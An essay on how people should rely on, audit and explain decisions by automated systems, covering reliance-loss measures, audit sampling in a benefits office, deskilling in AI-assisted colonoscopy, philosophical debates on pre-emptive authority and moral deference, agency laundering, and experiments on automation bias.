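An officer can overrule a system as often as she should and still choose the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures separately how much is lost by overruling at the wrong rate and by overruling in the wrong cases. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the person and the system is better on average. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the facts of each case and always makes the best choice between them.

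In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, always following the system scored 70, 20 well-chosen overrides raised the total to 80, and 20 random ones lowered it to 62. If 80 is the benchmark, an officer who never overrules the system loses 10 points by relying on it too much. An officer who makes 20 random overrides relies on the system as often as the ideal officer does, so she loses 18 points only because she overrules it in the wrong cases. In the framework, the first loss is reliance loss and the second is discrimination loss, each measured as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark.

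The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Participants accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. General warnings to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, because participants needed to know which kinds of question it got wrong.

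Another reanalysis looked at predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. People who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's relied on it at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Deciding first may therefore keep an officer from following the system too readily without making her better at recognising its mistakes. In a third experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers, so better checking could not have made much difference.

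### Sampling what nobody checks

Reading all the recommendations to grant would be worthwhile only if their error rate rose from 0.4% to 6%. But if officers follow every one without checking, the office will have no way of knowing that the rate has risen.

The rate can rise for several reasons, one of which is that the vendor may update the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program on cancers that screening had found. The older version, which MASAI used, gave its highest score to 87.1% of them, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist read would have fallen from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update was an improvement, but a clinic that kept its old estimate of q would have misjudged its risks, and a later update might make the program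 worse.

A program may also work less well in a new place than its developers reported. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that outside researchers tested when hospitals were already using it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis as the higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claimants can also change their behaviour. If dishonest applicants learn which answers produce "grant", wrong claims will accumulate among the grants even though the program has not changed.

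A random audit is a cheap way to detect such changes. The office picks past grants by lottery, and an auditor works through each one. If 1% of grants were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of files. A clean sample of 49 files would put the rate below the 6% break-even at the same confidence level.

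These figures hold only if the auditor finds every error in the files she reads. If she finds 60% of them, 300 clean files put the true rate below about 1.7%, which would still justify deferring on grants. A sample can also be too small to reveal a problem in one group. If 15 of the 300 claimants were self-employed and the auditor found no errors in their files, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 18%. An office that suspects a problem in that group should draw a separate sample of its files.

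An office may need to audit some grants even when an officer is right to accept each one unread. Reading a single file costs more than it can be expected to save, but the rule for single cases covers only the harm in that file, and a program can make the same mistake in thousands of files. A fault that led to 200 wrong decisions would do €1 million of harm at €5,000 each. An audit of 300 files costs €12,000, so it pays for itself if it raises the chance of preventing that harm by 1.2 percentage points.

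How often to repeat the audit depends on how quickly the error rate might change. Engineers studied a similar question, how often operators look at instruments. According to TU Delft's course slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, Senders found in 1984 that people's monitoring depended on how fast a signal varied and how many events it produced, not on how the instrument displayed it. Moray found two years later that experienced operators were more sensitive to these patterns. By the same logic, an office should audit soon after a software update or a change in the benefit rules, and can wait longer when little has changed.

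In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki also concluded that a missed failure does not prove the operator was complacent, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. To show complacency, an investigator has to compare how often the operator checked with how often she should have. The benefits officer who lets four wrong grants through in 916 may have followed the best available policy, and disciplining her would encourage her colleagues to start reading grants, at a net loss.

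### Whether checkers keep their skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers often leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, but an operator who rarely does the ordinary work may be out of practice when she has to take over. In terms of the rule, deference that was safe because d was high may itself lower d.

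The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI program can mark possible growths on the screen as they work. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used such a program and in 36.7% when they didn't.

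Zhou also reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of patients to 22.4%.

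This is a large drop in a short time, and Zhou gives reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed, and statistical adjustment may not have removed the effect of those differences. The study did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. If the decline is real, it could also have affected some earlier trials. Endoscopists who had come to depend on AI would do worse without it in the comparison group, making the program look more helpful than it was.

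A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Less experienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the before and after figures disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For experienced endoscopists, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change.

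The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. However, the Norwegian results do not rule out a modest lasting decline among experienced endoscopists, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, though endoscopists may improve over that time anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but their study included only six endoscopists.

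So it is uncertain whether deference reduces skill in colonoscopy, and more uncertain whether it would in a benefits office. But a modest loss could matter. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If d in the benefits office fell by the same proportion, from 60% to 47%, checking refusals would still be well worth the money at the original error rate. But in the variant where fewer than 8% of refusals are wrong, the gain from checking one would shrink from €52 to about €4. An office can guard against this by having its officers take turns as auditors and decide each sampled file before they see the system's answer. This would give them practice and show whether d was falling.

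## Where deference should stop

Deference saves an operator time, but an exception for wrong recommendations would require her to check the merits of every case to find them. Lackey raises this problem for Zagzebski, who recommends always following an expert but lets people drop one who says something outrageous. Lackey replies that a person has to compare a claim with what she already knows to recognise it as outrageous, and pre-emption was supposed to end that kind of weighing. An exception therefore works only if operators can apply it without redoing the reasoning.

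### Clear mistakes and great ones

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz distinguishes how large a mistake is from how easy it is to see. If exactly one number in a sum of about thirty contains a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without adding anything up. This mistake is clear, though it may be tiny. Another total could be out by several thousand, which is a great mistake but not a clear one, because nobody would know without redoing the sum. An authority can stop being binding when it makes a clear mistake and still save people work, but it would save them none if they had to check for great mistakes.

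Suppose a hospital program recommends 50 mg of morphine where a nurse usually sees 5 mg. She can notice the tenfold difference without knowing pharmacology, but she cannot tell at a glance that the dose is wrong, since a patient who has taken morphine for months may need far more than a new patient. The discrepancy is a good reason to stop and ask the prescriber, but not to give 5 mg on her own initiative.

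Suppose the benefits program produces a refusal addressed to a claimant whose death certificate is in the file. Nobody should send that letter. The mistake itself may be small, because the refusal could be correct, or the office could owe the estate only a few weeks' money. It matters more as evidence about the program, which has evidently failed to take a death into account, so the officer should check how it handled other claimants who have died.

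Letting doctors override a program only when it is clearly wrong does not protect patients from plausible misdiagnoses. Suppose a program suggests migraine for a woman whose headache comes from bleeding in the brain, and her symptoms fit both. Her doctor would have to take the history again or order a scan to discover the error. When an undetected error may be fatal, a further test can be worth doing even if errors are rare.

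A strong impression that something is wrong does not make a mistake clear, either. *Preemptive Authority* uses the Monty Hall puzzle as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let her switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because the two remaining doors seem equally good, but switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Many of them would think an expert who advised switching had made an obvious error. In Raz's sum, by contrast, the error is clear because anyone can apply a simple rule about fractions, however they feel about the total.

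Fluent language models make some mistakes that are clear in this sense. A drafted letter may name the wrong claimant, contradict its own second paragraph or give a date of birth later than the date of the claim. An invented court case looks just like a real one, but the operator can look it up in a minute without doing any legal reasoning, so an office can reasonably require that check every time. Omissions and misreadings are the hardest errors to catch, because the operator has to read the regulation or the file to find them. Examples are a rule stated without its exception and a summary of a file that leaves out the one payslip that matters.

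Good prose makes a model's errors harder to notice. Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign that the writer doesn't understand the subject, but a model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong. As models improve, they will probably make fewer obvious errors, so an operator who finds nothing odd in a hundred answers will have learned little about how many contain errors that are harder to spot.

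### The predatory expert

Experts can also abuse people's trust. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that pre-emption leaves their victims defenceless. One of her examples, as Hexsel reports it, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects and he tells her that the procedure is standard. Whether it is standard is a question in his field, so if his word replaces her own reasons on such questions, her sense that something is wrong counts for nothing and she ought to believe him.

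Pre-emptionists reply that an expert's word excludes only reasons within the expert's field. According to *Preemptive Authority*, a layperson may still use logic, knowledge from other fields and what she has heard from other experts. If a doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, she can refuse because she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. She may also rely on her own experience, so she need not believe a doctor who says she is not in pain when she feels pain.

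Hexsel also argues that a gynaecologist is about equally likely to call a procedure standard whether or not he is assaulting the patient. His statement therefore doesn't change the odds of assault, and she can go by everything else she has noticed. This seems right, and it requires no medical knowledge.

The reply works less well for people who have nobody else to ask. *Preemptive Authority* accepts that in a community cut off from other medical opinion, it could be rational to believe the doctor about the 4,000 pills. The paper also accepts that an isolated congregation should believe the sexist pastor in Lackey's example. It points out that rational beliefs can be false. But abusers often isolate their victims, and on this view isolation also removes the victims' grounds for doubt.

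An opaque program puts its operator in a similar position. Suppose a drug company secretly pays a software vendor to make a hospital program favour its painkiller. Each recommendation is plausible and comes with a note that it is consistent with guidelines. The doctor can reason like Hexsel's patient and ignore the note, since it would appear whether or not anyone had paid for the recommendation. But this only removes a reason to trust the recommendation and doesn't show her that it is wrong. The patient also had evidence of the assault in front of her, while the doctor sees a reasonable drug for a patient in pain. If she has stopped forming her own opinion about painkillers, she may not notice that she now prescribes one brand far more often than before.

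Weighing all the evidence in each case, as Lackey recommends, would not necessarily expose the vendor, because no single case looks wrong. The evidence against the vendor is in its contracts and in prescribing figures from many hospitals. Pre-emptionists are right that the doctor may use such evidence, but when the source is opaque, that permission helps her little unless an auditor or regulator collects the evidence and tells her about it.

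### Manifestly unlawful orders

International criminal law contains an exception much like the one for clear mistakes. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, deals with people who commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction because a government or a military or civilian superior ordered it. The order does not relieve them of responsibility unless three conditions all hold:

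- they had a legal obligation to obey;
- they did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is relevant mainly to war crimes.

A program's recommendation is only advice, so "the system recommended it" does not meet the first condition. An operator could invoke only a person's order to follow the system. Suppose a commander orders an analyst to approve every target that a program nominates, and the program nominates a hospital full of patients. The order may have seemed lawful when she received it, but once she can see what the target is, she can hardly claim that the attack was not manifestly unlawful.

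The strongest objection is that the rule requires less of people when they are shown less information. If the analyst's screen shows only coordinates and a score, the attack may be just as unlawful without being manifestly so to her. A commander who wanted compliant analysts would then have a reason to show them less. The rule for subordinates cannot fix this by itself, because nobody can reasonably expect an analyst to recognise a hospital from its coordinates. The people who decided what the screen would show should be held accountable for that choice.

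The idea behind Article 33 carries over to ordinary decisions about benefits, though the article itself does not cover them. An instruction to follow the system can excuse an officer for enforcing a subtle misreading of the regulations that she had no reason to suspect. It is a much weaker excuse if the screen shows her that the program refused a claim because of the claimant's race.

### Deferring on moral questions

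Some decisions remain unsettled even when everyone agrees on the facts and the law. Suppose the office overpaid a woman by €3,000 because her husband, who has since left, hid his earnings. The rules let an officer waive repayment if collecting it would be unjust. The program recommends collecting. If the officer accepts that recommendation because it came from the program, she is deferring on a purely moral question.

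Many people find it stranger to believe that an act is wrong only because somebody said so than to defer about a drug dose. Sarah McGrath has discussed this puzzle. Alison Hills argues that a person who defers about right and wrong lacks moral understanding. She may know that collecting a particular debt is unjust, but she can't explain why or work out what to do when the next case differs slightly. If she waives the debt, she isn't acting on the reasons that make waiving it right, so her act deserves less credit.

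David Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people a decision affects. If an officer knows that an adviser judges her cases better than she does, she increases the risk of treating the person affected unjustly by deciding for herself. Enoch argues that it would be self-indulgent to accept that risk for the sake of her own moral understanding. Paulina Sliwa, in a passage Lackey quotes, adds that advice is useful to people who suspect their own bias because it lets them stop reflecting before they rationalise.

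Enoch's argument seems stronger than Hills's when someone else will suffer from the mistake. The woman has little interest in whether her officer becomes wiser. But Enoch's argument depends on the officer knowing that the adviser is more reliable, and McGrath's earlier work, which Lackey also quotes, casts doubt on whether the officer can know this. Experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent and uncontroversial check on who is right, and we have none for moral expertise. An auditor can find out whether a claimant had a second job but has no similar way to find out whether it was just to collect €3,000, so the program has no comparable track record on such questions.

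The office can still test the program on easy cases, and could reject it if, for example, it labels it fair to refuse claimants because of their race. But passing easy cases is weak evidence about the hard ones. The program may also be able to report accurately that officers collected the debt in 80% of similar cases, which is useful if the officer wants to treat people consistently. Past officers may have been too harsh, though, so their record doesn't show that collecting is just.

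### Explaining a decision to the people under it

Even correct deference can leave an operator unable to explain a decision to the person affected. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who is off work when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reviews them and only has time to tell her that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but thinks she should not assert it as an expert, because she cannot answer the patient's questions. Matilda could at least say whose diagnosis it was and send the patient to that colleague. A benefits officer who defers to a program can do the same only if somebody in the office can explain the program's refusals.

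Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that using power permissibly requires such explanations. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful follow proper procedures and have the public's authorisation. He imagines a town that secretly deputises 1,000 randomly chosen litter constables and keeps no record. When a constable orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot establish that the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

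His main real example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. It used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which he truthfully reported no earnings, so the system records a debt. An explanation of the rule was enough to show that the government should not have applied it. An officer who knew only that the system had found a debt could not have seen this.

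Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person whose case it is. They don't have to explain every decision, as long as they can when asked, and explaining the whole system may be enough. An officer could therefore accept grants unread and still meet the requirement. The office could also give sensitive details to the public's representatives instead of publishing them, so that dishonest applicants couldn't exploit them.

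The most serious objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. A patient would choose a treatment that doctors can't explain over one they can if it worked better. Lazar replies that opacity is often tolerable in medicine because trials can verify the results, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. Governments and companies that use opaque systems often meet none of these conditions.

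This reply narrows the objection but does not quite defeat it. The benefits office could verify many refusals by re-examining the files. If an opaque program wrongly refused 10 people and an explainable one wrongly refused 48, most claimants would have good reason to prefer the opaque one. But they would need to know those figures and who had checked them, so the office would still have to explain its testing and procedures, though not necessarily each calculation.

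### Agency laundering

An institution can also use a system to avoid explaining itself. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call one way of doing this agency laundering, by comparison with mixing illegal cash into the income of a legitimate business. On their definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
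2. They ensure that another person or process plays a part in causing what happens there.
3. They present that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure their own part.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for things for which they are responsible.

Their simplest example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair appoints a committee of people who agree, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. In a variant, the chair expects any committee to vote for abolition, but appoints one out of a sincere commitment to democracy. The variant is not laundering, because the chair has no hidden reasons left to explain.

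A benefits manager who wants to pay fewer self-employed claimants could hide that aim by trying several programs, buying the one that refuses them most often, and telling the public that a neutral algorithm decides. A manager who bought the same program because it was the most accurate in a fair test, and published the test, would be giving her real reason.

The two managers may look the same from outside, since the difference lies in their reasons. It is also less clear what counts as laundering when nobody planned the result. Rubel and colleagues regard Facebook as a clear case. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could target a category of users called "Jew hater", and that Facebook's system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users entered in their profiles, and an executive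 said that the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues think that was no doubt true, so a critic could say that Facebook was merely careless. Their best answer is that even if the categories came about through carelessness, laundering concerns how a company responds when people ask it to account for them. The record Lazar demands, of who decided what and with whose authority, would make both carelessness and laundering easier to detect.

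The definition allows the intermediary to be a person, so an office can also launder its agency through the operator. Suppose a manager gives officers 30 seconds per refusal and no access to the files, then assures claimants that a trained officer reviewed every case. Rubel and colleagues hold that moral responsibility for an outcome requires, among other conditions, access to the relevant information, which the officers lacked. An officer may still be at fault for letting the office call her click a review, but the manager has to answer for the refusals.

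## Automation bias and how experiments measure it

An officer who has 30 seconds per refusal and cannot open the file will confirm nearly every wrong refusal the program makes. A colleague who has plenty of time and can open the file, but never does, may have the same error rate. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people follow wrong recommendations, and much of the difficulty is in determining whether a person who didn't check could have done so.

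### Where the term comes from

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in a 1996 book chapter on automated decision aids, when cockpit computers had begun to plan routes and diagnose faults. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues later tested the idea on pilots in simulated flights. They use the term for errors that people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For a pilot, the heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to read the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

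These errors take two forms. *Automation*, Skitka's report on five studies for NASA, describes an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A person makes a commission error by following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. The same mistake can be either kind, depending on how the system presents its output. If the benefits program shows "grant" beside an ineligible claim and the officer accepts it, she makes a commission error. If the program only flags suspicious claims and does not flag this one, paying it is an omission error.

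Later definitions depend on what the operator should have done. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. The officer who accepts grants unread seems to be biased under the original definition, because she has replaced vigilance with a shortcut. She is not biased under the later one, because the effort of reading those files would outweigh the benefit. The later definition is preferable because a bias should be a mistake, but it is harder to apply, since an experimenter has to establish how much reliance was warranted before calling any of it excessive.

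### Complacency, anchoring and aversion

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey compared automation bias with complacency, which is checking an automated system too little. They argued that the two overlap and that both depend on how people direct their attention. Complacency concerns what the operator looks at, while automation bias shows in what she decides. An operator who doesn't look at a gauge she should have checked is complacent even if the gauge was normal. An operator who reads every gauge, sees that they contradict the computer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias without complacency.

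Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they saw beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. The wheel carried no information about the question, so any influence it had was an error. But an operator who moves towards a tested program's recommendation may be right to do so, because the recommendation does carry information.

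The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting automated advice that one has good reason to follow. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The same operator can make both mistakes, for example by accepting wrong recommendations about self-employed claimants and rejecting correct ones about pensioners.

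### What to compare an error with

An operator who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same error without it. Experimenters therefore need to know how often people err on the same cases with no recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from a computer raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If clinicians misjudged 20 cases in 100 unaided, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. A researcher who tested only the group with wrong advice might attribute all 25 errors to the computer's advice.

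Even when a recommendation causes an error, the error shows bias only if the operator had some reason to doubt the recommendation, such as a payslip that contradicted it, and the time and access to find that reason. As Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency, a missed failure does not prove that the operator should have checked more. If an experiment showed officers only the four wrongly granted claims, an officer who sensibly accepts grants without checking them would have an error rate of 100%.

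In most experiments, there is some risk that researchers will mistake reasonable reliance for automation bias. If a system failed once in 1,000 cases, researchers would need thousands of trials to observe a few failures, so they plant failures at a much higher rate. Participants usually don't know that rate. If they rely on the system as much as they would on a good commercial product, they will make many errors without having misjudged anything they could have known.

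### A simulated flight with planted failures

Skitka's first study for NASA largely avoids these problems. She gave 80 students a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. For half the students, a computer also announced these events and told them what to do.

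Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The computer failed to announce six of these events, and for another six it gave a directive that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the computer could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who checked the relevant instrument therefore had a conclusive reason to ignore a wrong directive.

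| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the computer did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses in total, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The comparison for omission errors is good because both groups faced the same six events without a prompt. Students who had the computer missed 41% of these events, while those who never had it missed 3%. Commission errors can't be compared this way, because the group without the computer received no directives. Students with the computer followed 65% of the wrong directives, even though they knew their instruments were right. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

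Rosbach and colleagues describe automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible. That description doesn't fit these students, who guessed that the computer was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable. They seem to have known that the computer could be wrong, but not to have acted on that knowledge when it was.

Students with the computer did not track the target significantly better than those without it, which gives little support to the defence that they had better uses for their attention, such as the joystick. They did give more correct responses overall, with about 11 more over the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer over the 12 where the computer failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse computer, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

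*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) seems to describe the same experiment, and its summary states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but in the NASA report the aided students had the higher total. Both results matter to an airline deciding whether to install such a computer, because the total shows whether pilots make fewer mistakes overall and the errors made when the aid failed show which mistakes will remain.

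The experiment shows that an aid can make people less watchful even when they know it is imperfect and have a reliable way to check it. It can't show how often this happens in a cockpit, because the participants were students with a few minutes' practice and no lives were at risk if they missed a gauge.

### Recording what operators open

The students in Skitka's study who followed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or they may have looked and believed the computer instead. Her later studies tried to separate these explanations by describing situations, on paper or on screen, in which the automated information was no more prominent than the rest. If a person still follows the computer in such a case, failing to look is not enough to explain it.

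In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey took the more direct approach of recording what operators looked at. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until participants opened them, so the software could log each one they viewed. The researchers compared the readings participants opened with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

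Logging which readings participants open measures complacency separately from its consequences. A participant who accepts a correct diagnosis without opening any readings has made no error, but the log shows that she would not have caught a wrong one. Another participant may open every reading she needs and still follow a wrong diagnosis. More time would probably help the first participant, but the second would need to understand the readings better or give them more weight.

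However, people can open a reading without understanding it, just as an officer can open a file without taking in the payslips. Full verification is also a demanding standard, and may not be worthwhile if the aid is very reliable.

### Answering before and after the advice

Many experiments ask people for their own answer, show them the advice and then let them revise. The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of cases in which they change their answer. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

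weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, a program's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved half the distance to the program's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the program's. A negative value means that she moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the program's, because the difference between the two is the denominator and is then zero.

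According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI program moved about 54%. Whether either figure is too high depends on how accurate the advice is. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the program is

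(person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (program's error)²]

where "error" means the typical size of a mistake (the standard deviation). With equal errors the best weight is 0.5. If the pathologist is typically out by 10 percentage points and the program by 5, it is 100/125, or 0.8, so she should have answered 56%. By settling on 50%, she relied on the program too little. If their errors also tend to go the same way, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 1 and she should simply adopt the program's number.

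Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages on 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's predictions. The experts worked through half of the images under time pressure. Their final estimates depended almost as much on the program's predictions as on their own first estimates, and more so when they were short of time. The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect. But the program improved the experts' performance overall, so giving its predictions substantial weight was apparently sensible. Evidence of bias would have to show that the experts gave the predictions more weight than the program's accuracy justified.

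Their other measure comes closer to that by counting "negative consultations", cases in which the program's wrong advice overturned an expert's correct first answer. The rate was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical specialties. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. More experienced experts relied on the program less.

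Some of the 7% may have had nothing to do with the program. People who estimate the same quantity twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers, so some right answers will turn into wrong ones by chance. Having people repeat the task without the program would show how many.

Negative consultations also leave out false confirmation, where the operator's first answer is wrong and the program gives the same answer. If a pathologist wrongly estimates 40% and the program also gives 40%, she has no other answer to switch to. She will probably feel more confident, and she has lost a chance to order the test that would have corrected both estimates. Rosbach and colleagues had studied confirmation bias in pathology earlier and treat it as a separate problem. But the harm to a patient is the same as if the program had led the pathologist to abandon a right answer.

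*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before thinking for themselves. The effect appeared in both physicians and laypeople, and was particularly strong in physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. Experiments that ask people to answer before seeing the advice may therefore underestimate how much people rely on a system that shows its answer as soon as they open a file.

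Researchers could avoid some of these complications by asking participants whether the advice helped them, but participants may not know. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence.

### Wrong suggestions for trained readers

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether expertise protects people against wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all right, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

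| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time, although they had the mammogram in front of them.

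Comparing right and wrong suggestions exaggerates the harm of wrong ones, because right suggestions help. Without a suggestion, the very experienced radiologists' accuracy would probably have been somewhere between 45.5% and 82.3%, so a wrong suggestion lowered it by less than the full 37 points. They also had some reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were right, which is unlikely for a system that is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. It was then wrong in 30% of cases. But the radiologists could judge each image for themselves, so the system's record alone does not excuse them.

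Another question is whether training in AI helps people avoid automation bias when they use language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, with ChatGPT's recommendations available if they wanted them. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

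Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for them and the next steps proposed. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

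These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Only three of the flawed group's six cases contained an error, so if the group's scores on the other three were unaffected, its scores on the flawed cases were about 23 points lower. The averages also include participants who did not look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

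The physicians meet most of the conditions for calling their errors a bias. They had more than 12 minutes per case, could use their usual reference works, and had learned that language models make mistakes. But Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. Both groups had ChatGPT and only the quality of its advice differed, so the trial cannot distinguish trust in a machine from trust in any plausible source. Distinguishing them would have required a group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

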